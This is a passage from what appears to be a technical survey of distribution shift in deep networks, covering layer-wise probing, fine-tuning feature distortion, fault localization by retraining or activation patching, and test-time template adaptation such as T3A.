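With source data, the earlier layer leads by 8 to 26 points. With balanced data, its lead shrinks to between 0.1 and 3.2 points, though in another of the paper's comparisons it leads by 6.3 points on MultiCelebA. Most of the information needed for these tasks is therefore still in z, and the earlier layers mainly make it easier for a classifier to find when the data are biased. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the results support the view that the problem is in the classifier.

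Other shifts give better evidence that information is lost. When Uselis and Oh fitted the classifiers with plenty of target labels, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat z by 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 on CIFAR-100-C. For vision transformers, the differences on the same datasets were only 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points.

Earlier layers of a ResNet produce longer feature vectors, which could give their probes an advantage. On CIFAR-10-C, the sixth of eight blocks outputs 4,096 numbers per image, compared with 512 for z. Uselis and Oh therefore reduced the output of every block to its 512 main directions of variation. Accuracy for the sixth block fell from 75.3% to 74.6%, compared with 69.9% for z, so vector length explains little of the sixth block's lead.

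The information might also be present in z in a form that a linear classifier can't use. To test this, a small neural network with one hidden layer was fitted to the same features. It raised average accuracy for z from 70.3% to 71.0%, while a linear classifier on the best earlier block averaged 75.7%. For the deep network and corruptions tested, the last feature layers seem to lose useful information.

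When the probes used only source data, the gains were smaller on most datasets without a spurious correlation. They ranged from 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the network. On ImageNet variants, the gain from the best earlier layer was about 2 points for silhouettes and for images whose texture conflicts with their shape. The gain was 0.9 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, and 0.3 points on ImageNet-R.

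### How much of the gain comes from choosing the layer

Part of these gains may come from how Uselis and Oh chose the layer. In the tests with source data, they trained the probes without shifted images but used labeled shifted images to select the layer. For CIFAR-10-C, they used half of the shifted test images for this selection. For the ImageNet variants, and for the main tests with plenty of target labels, they selected the layer by its score on the test images themselves.

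Random error alone can make the best of several layers look better than it is. If seven layers were equally accurate and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest measurement would be 1.35 points too high on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, since the layers are tested on the same images and tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, the gains of 0.3 and 0.9 points on ImageNet variants are too small to be strong evidence.

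Chance can't explain the 26-point gain on CelebA, but selecting the layer requires a held-out set of labelled, shifted images. Refitting the classifier on z with that same set gives 88.6% instead of 82.0%, so the method is less useful in practice than the comparison with source data suggests.

A fixed rule for choosing the layer would avoid the need for target labels. On all three spurious-correlation datasets, the block just before the penultimate layer did better than z. With source data on Waterbirds, it reached 86.7%, so always using this block would keep 7.3 of the 7.7 points gained. But Uselis and Oh noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and on CelebA an even earlier block did best.

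### Why earlier layers transfer better

Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers respond less to the shift. For each group g and layer l, they compute a sensitivity score,

sₗ = | 1 − dₗ(P, T) / dₗ(P, P) |,

where P contains the group's training images and T its test images. The function dₗ(A, B) is the average squared distance between the layer's features for an image from A and an image from B. If training images of blond men are at an average squared distance of 10 from each other and 15 from test images of blond men, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means that the test images are as close to the training images as the training images are to each other.

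On CelebA and MultiCelebA, rare groups scored much higher at the penultimate layer than at earlier ones. This is hard to explain as a response to distribution shift, because blond men in the test set look like those in the training set, and the shift changes only their frequency relative to other groups. More likely, the network has memorized the few blond men it trained on, giving them features that other blond men don't share. Uselis and Oh also mention memorization as a possible cause.

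Memorization would explain the pattern in the table. A classifier fitted to the training features learns where the memorized images lie, which helps little with new images. A classifier fitted to fresh images from a balanced set learns where new images from the rare groups lie, so it does much better on the same z.

On corrupted images, the cause may be closer to neural collapse. Uselis and Oh measured the ratio of the variance within classes to the squared distance between class means. In their ResNet-18s, this ratio was lowest at the penultimate layer, even on CIFAR-10-C, where an earlier layer gave higher accuracy. Some corrupted images presumably end up deep inside the wrong class's cluster.

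### Combining several layers

A classifier can use features from every layer instead of just one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, joined these features into one vector. They fitted a linear classifier to it on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature toward zero together. They then kept the features with the largest weights and fitted a final classifier to them on balanced images that the network had not trained on.

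| Dataset | Worst group, last-layer features | Worst group, features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 | 69.7 |

Using all layers gave mixed results. It hurt performance on Waterbirds, and the gain on HAM10000 is no larger than the reported variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is clearer, but Kirichenko and colleagues had already reached 88.3% there with last-layer features alone. Most of the selected features also came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more came from early layers. They attribute this to strong spurious features in those layers, so some of the extra information that early layers may keep is misleading.

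De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matter*, combined layers without using any target labels. They treat the outputs z₁, …, z_L of successive blocks as a trajectory and fit a linear probe to each update,

uₗ = zₗ₊₁ − zₗ.

The method uses held-out source images to choose which probes to keep and how to weight them. It outputs (1 − α)q + αp, where q is the prediction from the final features, p is the weighted prediction from the updates, and α is also chosen on source data. Averaging any several classifiers usually helps a little, so the baseline was an average of classifiers fitted only to the final features.

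On CIFAR-100-C, the average gain over that comparison was positive for all six networks and largest for a ResNet-50, at 3.1 points. On domain generalization benchmarks, the gains averaged 3.0 points on PACS and 0.65 on OfficeHome, but only 39 of the 48 combinations of network and target domain improved. No target label influenced these choices, so selection on the target can't explain the gains.

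These gains may have little to do with distribution shift, however. On clean images from 12 datasets, the same method beat a single classifier on the final features in 71 of 72 comparisons, by an average of 4.4 points. The encoders were pretrained on other data, and their final features evidently omit details that help with a new task even when there is no shift. Most of the benefit also seems to come from using several layers rather than from probing updates. Probes on updates scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than probes on the layers' ordinary outputs for four networks, and about the same for the other two.

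Results on out-of-distribution detection (flagging inputs unlike the training data) also favour combining layers over replacing the last one. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) applied each network's own output stage to the features of every layer. A single earlier layer rarely beat the final one, but averaging scores from a few layers helped some networks considerably, especially CLIP models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, averaging reduced the share of unfamiliar images that one CLIP model missed from 42% to 31%. The weak results for single earlier layers don't show that those layers contain less information, because an output stage fitted to the last layer works poorly on earlier ones.

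### A larger survey of transformers

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, with more than 144,000 probes, in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They tested 15 vision models on 18 datasets and nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks. They probed the output of each whole transformer block and of each component inside it, such as attention and the feed-forward network.

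In one experiment, probes trained on clean CIFAR-10 images were tested on corrupted ones. As the corruption grew more severe, the best probe moved to an earlier layer and outperformed a probe on the final output by a wider margin. One would expect this if late layers amplify the corruption or respond more strongly to it. *Layer by layer, module by module* found a similar trend across datasets in one vision transformer, whose final layers did worse the further the data were from the pretraining data.

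Odonnat and colleagues call these "oracle" gains because finding the best location requires the test scores. They also tried a fixed location for the vision models, the activations inside the last block's feed-forward network. This recovered 42% of the oracle gain on average across all datasets, but it did much worse on corrupted images. On the three corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 in the main comparison, the best location gained an average of 1.6 points across four models of 307 million parameters, while the fixed location gained only 0.2.

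The fixed location is in the last block, so its gains don't come from going back to an earlier layer. Probing there recovered more of the oracle gain than probing the ordinary output of the best block for each dataset, which recovered 32%. One possible reason is that the activations there form a longer vector than the block's output. If so, some of the apparent information loss may come from giving the probe more features.

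More extensive pretraining seems to leave less to recover. The best location removed 15.7% of the error for supervised vision transformers but only 7.6% for DINOv3, which was pretrained on the most data. The models also differ in other ways, so Odonnat and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the amount of pretraining. In a separate test, they fine-tuned a model on the new data. Before fine-tuning, a middle layer was best when the new data differed greatly from the pretraining data. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily toward the last layers. Late layers can therefore learn to keep the information if they are trained on data that require it.

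In language models, the best place to probe was usually between 50% and 70% of the way through the network. Probing one component at 60% depth improved average accuracy by 2.4 points over the final output, although Odonnat and colleagues chose that depth using the same results. Those experiments used tasks that were new to the models rather than shifted versions of an old one. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests shift more directly, with probes that estimate how uncertain a language model's answers are. Probes on most layers did about equally well on data like their training data, but on shifted data those on the middle layers held up better than those on the early or final ones.

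### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace this damage to the new classifier attached to the pretrained network. The classifier usually starts with random or zero weights, and while it is still inaccurate, gradient descent changes the feature extractor to compensate, but only for the kinds of input that occur in the source data.

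The one-feature network from the earlier example of forgetting also shows this mechanism. In f(x) = v(b · x), v is the classifier and b is the feature extractor. The correct output is now x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced a perfect extractor, b = (1, 1). Although x₂ is always zero in the source data, fitting only v gives v = 1, which is correct for every input.

If we now train both parts, starting from v = 0, v² − |b|² again stays constant, here at −2. The second entry of b never changes because no source input involves x₂. Training ends when v times the first entry of b equals 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ (1.27, 1). The source error is then zero, but the output for the input (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1. Changing v alone can no longer correct this without making the output for (1, 0) wrong, because the two entries of b are no longer equal.

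Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks whose target contains directions absent from the source. Their lower bound on the target error depends on

φ² = | (v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)² |,

which measures how far the initial classifier v₀ is from the ideal one, v*. When the pretrained features are good enough, the bound is positive throughout training, so stopping early doesn't prevent the damage.

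The remedy is to fit the classifier first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the classifier would start at v = 1, where the source error is already zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested the methods on ten distribution shifts. They used networks pretrained by CLIP and other methods, and trained them only on source labels.

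| Method | Average source accuracy | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Fit only the classifier | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fit the classifier, then fine-tune everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fitting only the classifier beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to closely match their source datasets. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target accuracy to decide when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for fitting only the classifier.

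Measurements of the features partly support the explanation. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. Source features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear theory features in entirely new directions wouldn't move at all. Fitting the classifier first had a much clearer effect, reducing the movement to about 0.001 for both.

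Fine-tuning can distort features without making them worse overall. In refitting experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues and by Kirichenko and colleagues, fine-tuned features usually did better than purely pretrained ones. Kumar and colleagues fitted their classifiers on the source, so a mismatch between the classifier and the target's features also lowers fine-tuning's scores in their tests. They also found that fine-tuning could do better on the target when the pretrained features were lower quality.

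Fitting the classifier first has since become a common precaution, according to *Proxy-FDA* (2025). Other methods average the original and fine-tuned models, reuse the pretraining loss during fine-tuning, or penalise changes to the weights or features. *Proxy-FDA* tries to preserve which images are neighbours in feature space.

With a suitable objective, fine-tuning can even make features more robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on tissue images from five medical centres absent from its fine-tuning data. It measured how well clusters of features matched known labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. After fine-tuning, the clusters scored 0.01 against labels for the medical centre and 0.67 against labels for whether the tissue contained cancer. Eight of the ten models studied also ranked better on a general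 benchmark after fine-tuning.

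## What refitting one part of a network can show about where the fault lies

All three positions rely on the inference that if refitting one part of a network reduces the error, the error was in that part. Iwasawa and Matsuo's results on VLCS give reason to doubt this, since a new classifier and a new feature extractor each removed most of the same error. For one class of shifts, the inference fails completely, because the question of which part is at fault has no answer.

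### When the location is undefined

Suppose a shift turns every feature vector z into z′ = A z + b, with the same matrix A and vector b for all inputs. If A is invertible, one can correct the features by computing A⁻¹(z′ − b), which equals z, and passing the result to the old classifier. Or one can leave the features alone and replace W with W A⁻¹ and c with c − W A⁻¹ b. The new scores are

W A⁻¹ (A z + b) + c − W A⁻¹ b = W z + c,

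which are exactly the source scores. The two repairs are the same calculation with the brackets in different places. One can say that the features moved or that the classifier is out of date, and no test of the network's outputs could favour either description. The earlier example in which both class means move up by 1.5 is a case of this, with A = 1 and b = 1.5.

The derivation fails if A is singular, meaning that it maps some nonzero direction n to zero. Two inputs whose features differ only by n then have the same z′. Suppose cats are at (1, 1) and dogs at (1, −1), and the shift sets the second entry to zero. Both classes are then at (1, 0), so no classifier can separate them. If the shift sets the first entry to zero instead, the classes remain separable. In general, a new classifier can restore every source score only if W n = 0 for every direction n that A maps to zero.

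A shift can also be invertible in theory but destroy information in practice. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the shift shrinks the feature by a factor of 100 and then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The class means are now −0.01 and 0.01, and the best threshold is only 83% accurate. Multiplying the feature by 100 would restore the means but also enlarge the noise.

In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) provide a real case in which the fault's location is undefined. Their method subtracts the average target feature vector m from every z′ and leaves the classifier unchanged. They describe this as realigning the features, but W(z′ − m) + c equals W z′ + (c − W m), so changing only the classifier's constants would have the same effect. On ImageNet-C, the method raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, and its accuracy on images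 with reduced contrast from 32.6% to 58.2%. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (2026) starts from the same kind of equation but recalibrates the classifier, using A and b estimated for a network whose features drift as it learns new classes.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, noted this equivalence for a linear classifier of cat and dog faces, where transforming the features of a rotated image gave the same scores as transforming the classifier. They also tested AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, whose error rose from 43% to 75% when the images were turned upside down. They then inserted a learned linear map after one convolutional layer and kept the rest of the network fixed. The error fell to 43% with the map after the first layer, 46% after the second and 51% after the fifth. The map after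 the fifth layer therefore removed three quarters of the added error, even though only the input had changed.

It is unclear how often real shifts take this form. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026) lists several experimental settings in which linear or affine maps captured the differences between representations. Such maps are less likely to capture the effects of random noise.

### A fault with a known location

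Under a natural shift, nobody knows in advance which layers are at fault, so nobody can check the inference. Lee and colleagues therefore created faults themselves by adding noise to one of the three blocks, or to the last layer, of a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. They then retrained one part at a time on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with everything else frozen. The table gives accuracy in percent.

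| Retrained part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Whole network | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the noisy part always brings accuracy to about 92%. When the noise is in one of the blocks, retraining any other single part leaves accuracy well below that. But when the noise is in the last layer, retraining the third block works just as well as retraining the last layer, presumably because the block can change its outputs to suit the damaged templates.

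Retraining the last layer does not make up for noise in the third block, giving only 62.0%. Retraining the second block when the last layer is noisy gives 61.0%, while retraining the last layer when the second block is noisy gives only 34.8%. For the first block, the difference is too small to matter given a standard error of 9 points. Earlier layers can thus make up for a faulty classifier far better than a classifier can make up for faulty earlier layers, at least when those layers are near the end of the network.

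This asymmetry does not extend to the blocks themselves, where the later block is the better substitute in all three pairs. For example, retraining the second block to compensate for a fault in the first gives 68.8%, while retraining the first for a fault in the second gives 27.7%.

When retraining a late block repairs a network, we learn little about whether the classifier was at fault. Complete repair by retraining the last layer is more informative, since it happened only when the noise was in that layer. Retraining the first block also restored full accuracy only when the noise was in that block. This gives some support to Lee and colleagues' interpretation of their results on corrupted images, where retraining the first block worked best. But other kinds of damage can give different results from random noise in the weights. If the third block's output had changed by an invertible linear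 map, a new last layer could have repaired the network completely.

### Edits to language models

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They compared where the language model GPT-J seems to store a fact with where the fact can be edited. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restored the model's original internal state at a few layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then replaced the fact using ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer.

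Across 652 facts, the location results did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, the method's usual target, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%. On a scale where 100% is the largest possible change, the average editing score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

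Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that where a fault appears to lie can depend on how well one makes the edit. From a model's 1,024 attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between words, they selected the 16 where a probe could best tell true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful, and edits to random heads had much less effect. When they optimized the edits by training, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training every layer. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

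These experiments concern facts and truthfulness rather than distribution shift, but they show that repairing a network by changing one part is weak evidence that the fault was in that part, unless the same effort fails when applied to other parts.

### What else can change the verdict

The number of target labels can determine which of two repairs works better, even when they are mathematically the same. With 2,048 features, a general linear correction of the features has about 300 times as many parameters as a new seven-class classifier. With a few hundred labels, fitting the classifier would probably work much better, and one might wrongly conclude that the classifier was at fault. Regularization also affects the comparison. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance*, for example, pulls the feature correction A toward the identity matrix in directions with little data, which makes A much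 easier to estimate.

A layer can look better than it is just because it has more features. To account for this, Rosenfeld and colleagues ran a control with the same number of pretrained features, and Uselis and Oh compared layers using the same number of features from each.

A failed linear refit doesn't prove that no linear repair exists, because the result can depend on the fitting method. Lenc and Vedaldi tested hand-designed image features that are only reordered when an image is rotated by 180°, so an exact linear map between the features before and after rotation must exist. The map had a million coefficients, and neither least squares nor ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, found it from 1,000 training images. A method that allowed only five nonzero coefficients per output recovered it without error.

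The size of the feature gap depends on which network is used for comparison. In Lee and colleagues' results on FMoW satellite images, retraining the whole of the smaller transformer trained with AdamW did worse than fitting a new last layer, which would make the feature gap −13.4 points. If the reference were instead the network with its last three blocks retrained, the gap would be 3.5 points. In the noise experiment, ordinary retraining of the whole network reached 87.8% after damage to the first block, while Auto-RGN, their gradient-based method, reached 92.0% with the same network and data.

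### Distance is not lost information

It is tempting to conclude that features have lost information when they end up far from where they were on the source. The one-dimensional example shows why this can be wrong. A common measure is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of two sets of features. For a single feature, its square is

(μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all source inputs, and μ′ and σ′ are those over all target inputs. If both class means move up by 1.5, this is 2.25, and the classes are as easy to separate as before. If both means land on 0.5, it is only 0.86, and the classes are impossible to separate.

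Xie and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Two corrupted test sets had nearly the same Fréchet distance from the training data (223.36 and 224.04), but accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. Across all corruptions and severities, Fréchet distance still explained 87% of the variation in error, averaged over three networks, while the distance between the centres of the predicted classes explained 97%. But that second measure groups images by the network's own predictions, so it can't distinguish a fault in the classifier from one in the features.

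Murphy and colleagues' measurements show that features can move far with little effect on accuracy. They measured the cosine similarity between features of the same ImageNet images with and without Gaussian noise, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The average was −0.44, so the noisy features pointed away from the clean ones, yet the network still classified 57.0% of the noisy images correctly. Subtracting the average noisy feature vector raised the similarity to 0.49 but accuracy only to 57.7%. Most of the displacement must have been in directions that hardly affect the differences between class scores.

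Bringing features closer to their source values can even be the wrong goal. For the upside-down images, Lenc and Vedaldi trained some maps to reproduce the original features and others to reduce classification error. From the third convolutional layer onward, the maps trained to reduce classification error classified the images much better, even though their features were further from the originals. Uselis and Oh's sensitivity score for each layer is also a ratio of distances, so a high score does not by itself show that the layer has lost information.

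### Intervening on the activations

Instead of retraining part of a network, one can change its activations (the values it computes for a particular input) and see whether the answer changes. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) did this with three vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The main test used 200 wrong answers from each model on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. Zhang tested whether the model had failed to detect the object or had represented the right answer internally without using it. This is closely related to the question of where a fault lies under distribution shift, although POPE does not involve a known shift.

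To read a middle layer, Zhang applied the model's own output layer to that layer's activations and noted which word scored highest. The study then sorted the errors into three categories:

- **Prior override:** the wrong answer matches the model's general tendency, which Zhang gives as "yes" for LLaVA and "no" for the other two.
- **Encoded but disconnected:** the wrong answer goes against that tendency, and at least one middle layer ranks the correct answer first.
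- **Perception failure:** the wrong answer goes against the tendency, and no middle layer in the chosen range ranks the correct answer first.

| | LLaVA | Qwen | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with the correct answer first in some middle layer | 74.5% | 91.0% | 68.5% |
| Prior override | 26% | 79% | 42% |
| Encoded but disconnected | 74% | 9% | 8% |
| Perception failure | 0% | 12% | 50% |
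| Answers corrected by replacing a layer's activations | 0 of 50 | 0 of 44 | At most 1 of 50 |

An error's category depends heavily on which layers one searches. In another run over a different range of layers, 56 of InternVL3's 200 errors counted as encoded but disconnected, instead of 16. Zhang also trained a classifier to predict the category from 24 measurements of the model's scores. It was 82.5% accurate on LLaVA but 68.0% accurate on Qwen, where always guessing the largest category would be 79.0% accurate.

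The last row of the table comes from activation patching. Zhang copied the activations at one layer and position from a question the model had answered correctly into the run on a question it had answered incorrectly, then let the model finish. The two questions always had different correct answers, so that the copied activations could not supply the right one. Almost no answers changed, and Zhang concluded that the correct answer in the middle layers does not causally affect the output.

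The design can't support that conclusion. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the model outputs "no". The correct answer to the other question must then be "no", and the model must have output "no" there too. The activations from that other question therefore favour "no", the model's existing wrong answer to the first. We would expect no corrections even if the middle layer completely determined the answer.

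Patching single attention heads has the same problem. Zhang reports no corrections in 12,600 attempts on Qwen, but the stated numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800, so it is unclear what the test covered. The one exception was a head in layer 20 of InternVL3, which corrected 13 of 50 answers when patched. In a second sample, it corrected 16 of 50, compared with none for a neighbouring head and 3 for a head in the layer before. Random noise of the same size corrected 7, not significantly fewer than 16 (p = 0.056). The head also did not directly push the output towards "yes" or "no", so some of its effect may come from disrupting the wrong answer rather than supplying the right one.

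The middle layers may also give correct answers simply because they favour "yes" regardless of the image. A middle layer ranked "yes" first in 95–100% of cases where the model's answer was wrongly "no", but ranked "no" first in fewer than 5% of cases where the model's answer was wrongly "yes".

Zhang's other interventions fit this explanation. Adding the scores from LLaVA's layer 12 to its final scores corrected 128 of 149 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. Telling Qwen to say "yes" when in doubt corrected 31 of 158 wrong "no" answers and none of 42 wrong "yes" answers. Zhang notes that applying one intervention to the whole benchmark does not raise overall accuracy, which is the result one would expect if it mainly replaced wrong "no" answers with wrong "yes" answers. A useful control would be to check how often the middle layers favour "yes" on questions that the model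 correctly answers "no".

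## How test-time template adjustment works and what it gains

Refitting a classifier requires target labels, which are rarely available after deployment. T3A instead uses the model's own predictions as labels and averages test features into new templates.

### The algorithm

Iwasawa and Matsuo give each class k a support set Sₖ, a collection of vectors whose average becomes the new template. At first it contains only the source template scaled to length one, wₖ/‖wₖ‖. For each batch of test inputs, which may be a single image, T3A takes five steps:

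1. **Pseudo-label.** Compute z = f(x) for each input and find the class with the highest source score, wₖ·z. (The formulas leave out the constants c.)
2. **Store.** Add z/‖z‖ to that class's support set.
3. **Filter.** For each stored vector, compute the entropy of the source classifier's probabilities, H = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Keep only the M vectors with the lowest entropy in each set.
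4. **Average.** Compute the new template tₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ s, summing over the vectors s in Sₖ.
5. **Predict.** Give each input in the batch the class with the highest z·tₖ.

The published formula for step 3 puts the cutoff at the M-th largest entropy. But M is the number of vectors to keep, so the intended cutoff must be the M-th smallest.

The support sets carry over from one batch to the next, but the source classifier always assigns the pseudo-labels, even after the templates have changed. Changes to the templates therefore can't improve or worsen the pseudo-labels.

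M has to be fixed before deployment. Iwasawa and Matsuo tried 1, 5, 20, 50, 100 and no limit, and chose the value that gave the best average accuracy on held-out source data.

T3A needs no gradients because it uses averaging instead of training. The feature extractor runs once per input, as it would without T3A, and the only notable extra computation is applying a second linear layer. T3A also has no learning rate to choose and no optimization that could diverge.

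### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each feature is a unit vector in a plane, described by its angle. The source templates point at 0° for class A and 90° for class B, which puts the boundary at 45°. On the target, A's features lie at 0°, 10° and 20°, and B's at 42°, 50° and 60°. The source classifier gets five of the six right but assigns B's feature at 42° to A.

Let all six arrive in one batch, with no filtering. A's support set then contains its template and the features at 0°, 10°, 20° and 42°. B's contains its template and the features at 50° and 60°. The averages are

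t_A ≈ (0.934, 0.237) and t_B ≈ (0.381, 0.877).

The two scores are equal at the angle θ for which

tan θ = (0.934 − 0.381) / (0.877 − 0.237) ≈ 0.86,

which is about 40.8°. The feature at 42° is now on B's side, even though its wrong pseudo-label helped build A's template. If the same six features kept arriving, the source templates would count for less and less, and the boundary would approach 33.6°.

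Filtering changes how far the boundary moves. With M = 4, T3A drops the 42° feature from A's set because it has the highest entropy there, and the boundary moves to 38.7°. With M = 1, the remaining vectors point in the same directions as the source templates, so the boundary stays at 45° and the error remains. This example has only one wrong pseudo-label, and with more, the boundary could move the wrong way.

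### The link to prediction entropy

Iwasawa and Matsuo relate T3A to earlier methods that train a network to make more confident predictions on test data. Confident predictions tend to be correct more often, and their networks made less confident predictions, with higher entropy, on unseen domains than on source domains. They argue that templates made from target features place the decision boundary where those features are sparse, so fewer inputs lie close to it. T3A reduced entropy in their measurements, although the algorithm does not minimize it directly.

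The example partly fits this explanation. With endless repetition, the nearest feature ends up 8.4° from the boundary, up from 3° at the start. But after the first update, the nearest feature is only 1.2° away, and entropy has risen for five of the six features. Entropy rises mainly because the new templates are closer together than the old ones. T3A can therefore correct an error without making predictions more confident.

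### Results on domain generalization

The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50. Iwasawa and Matsuo tuned its training settings on source data, so the starting accuracies differ slightly from those in their fine-tuning experiment. The last row shows the average gain across ten networks trained with default settings.

| | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
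| ERM | 77.7 | 83.6 | 66.4 | 46.5 | 68.6 |
| ERM with T3A | 80.0 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 47.0 | 70.1 |
| Gain | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average gain, ten networks | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

T3A raised average accuracy for each of the ten networks. The gain was smallest for ViT-B/16, at 0.6 points, and largest for Mixer-L16, which uses neither convolution nor attention, at 2.2 points. Accuracy rose in 38 of the 40 combinations of network and dataset, and both exceptions were on TerraIncognita.

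The gains are consistent but small. For the tuned ResNet-50, the improvement is statistically significant over 48 paired runs (p ≤ 0.01), but these are three runs on each of only 16 target domains. On PACS, T3A may mostly have made up for a weak ERM baseline, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported 85.5% accuracy for ERM alone.

T3A also adds less when training has made the domains look alike. For networks trained with CORAL, which matches the covariance of the features across domains, T3A raised average accuracy from 69.8% to 70.4% but lowered accuracy on TerraIncognita by 0.8 points. These tests used networks without batch normalization, which rescales features using the statistics of each batch. On a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, T3A raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 68.5% but lowered accuracy on TerraIncognita by 1.2 points.

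To check whether the gain depends on the training settings, Iwasawa and Matsuo applied T3A to 60 trained networks per target domain. They note that the third quartile of the gains is often above zero, which, taken literally, means only that at least a quarter of the networks improved in those domains.

T3A requires only a linear last layer, so it also works on data other than images. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline for models that read brain recordings.

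### The geometry of the templates

Lei, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *TTVD*, describe methods like T3A in terms of Voronoi diagrams. A Voronoi diagram divides space into cells around a set of points called sites, and each cell contains everything closer to its own site than to any other. A linear classifier produces a more general version, a power diagram, in which each site also has a weight. A feature z belongs to the class with the smallest value of

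‖z − μₖ‖² − vₖ².

If the site μₖ is wₖ/2 and the weight vₖ² is cₖ + ‖wₖ‖²/4, then ‖z − μₖ‖² − vₖ² equals ‖z‖² − (wₖ·z + cₖ). Since ‖z‖² is the same for every class, the class with the highest score wₖ·z + cₖ has the smallest value.

In T3A the constants are zero, so the weights depend only on the lengths of the templates. An average of unit vectors is shorter when the vectors point in more varied directions, so T3A tends to give more varied classes slightly smaller cells. In the two-dimensional example, rescaling both templates to length one would move the boundary from 40.8° to 40.4°. Without constants, every boundary also passes through the origin, so T3A would leave the threshold at 0 in the earlier one-dimensional example, where both class means move up by 1.5.

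TTVD uses gradients to move the target features toward Voronoi sites fixed at the source class means, so it is not a classifier-only method. T3A instead moves the templates toward the features. On CIFAR-10-C, TTVD's error was 20.5%, compared with 40.3% for T3A. With ordinary Voronoi cells, TTVD's error was 28.4%, so most of its advantage over T3A probably comes from updating the features rather than from the more elaborate cells.

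Lei and colleagues also compare T3A with AdaNPC, which stores labelled source features, adds test features as they arrive, and classifies each input by its nearest neighbours. On four kinds of blur from ImageNet-C, the average error was 74.8% for AdaNPC and 89.6% for T3A. But in their own tests with smaller batches, T3A's error on the same blurs was about 82%. Batch size should hardly affect T3A, so AdaNPC's true advantage may be closer to 8 points than 15.

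*Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) also keeps the whole network frozen. Its method, CASTER, uses each target batch to estimate an affine map that transfers the source class statistics to the target. The method suits shifts of the form z′ = Az + b.

### Feature caches for CLIP

CLIP-type models get their initial templates from a text encoder, which turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector. The model assigns each image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's own. Adapting these templates while the image encoder stays frozen is the same kind of change that T3A makes.

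The best-known method of this kind is TDA, which Karmanov and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), it builds on Tip-Adapter, a method that stores the features of a few labelled images in a cache. TDA fills the cache with pseudo-labelled test images instead. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its prediction rule, which for class k amounts to the score

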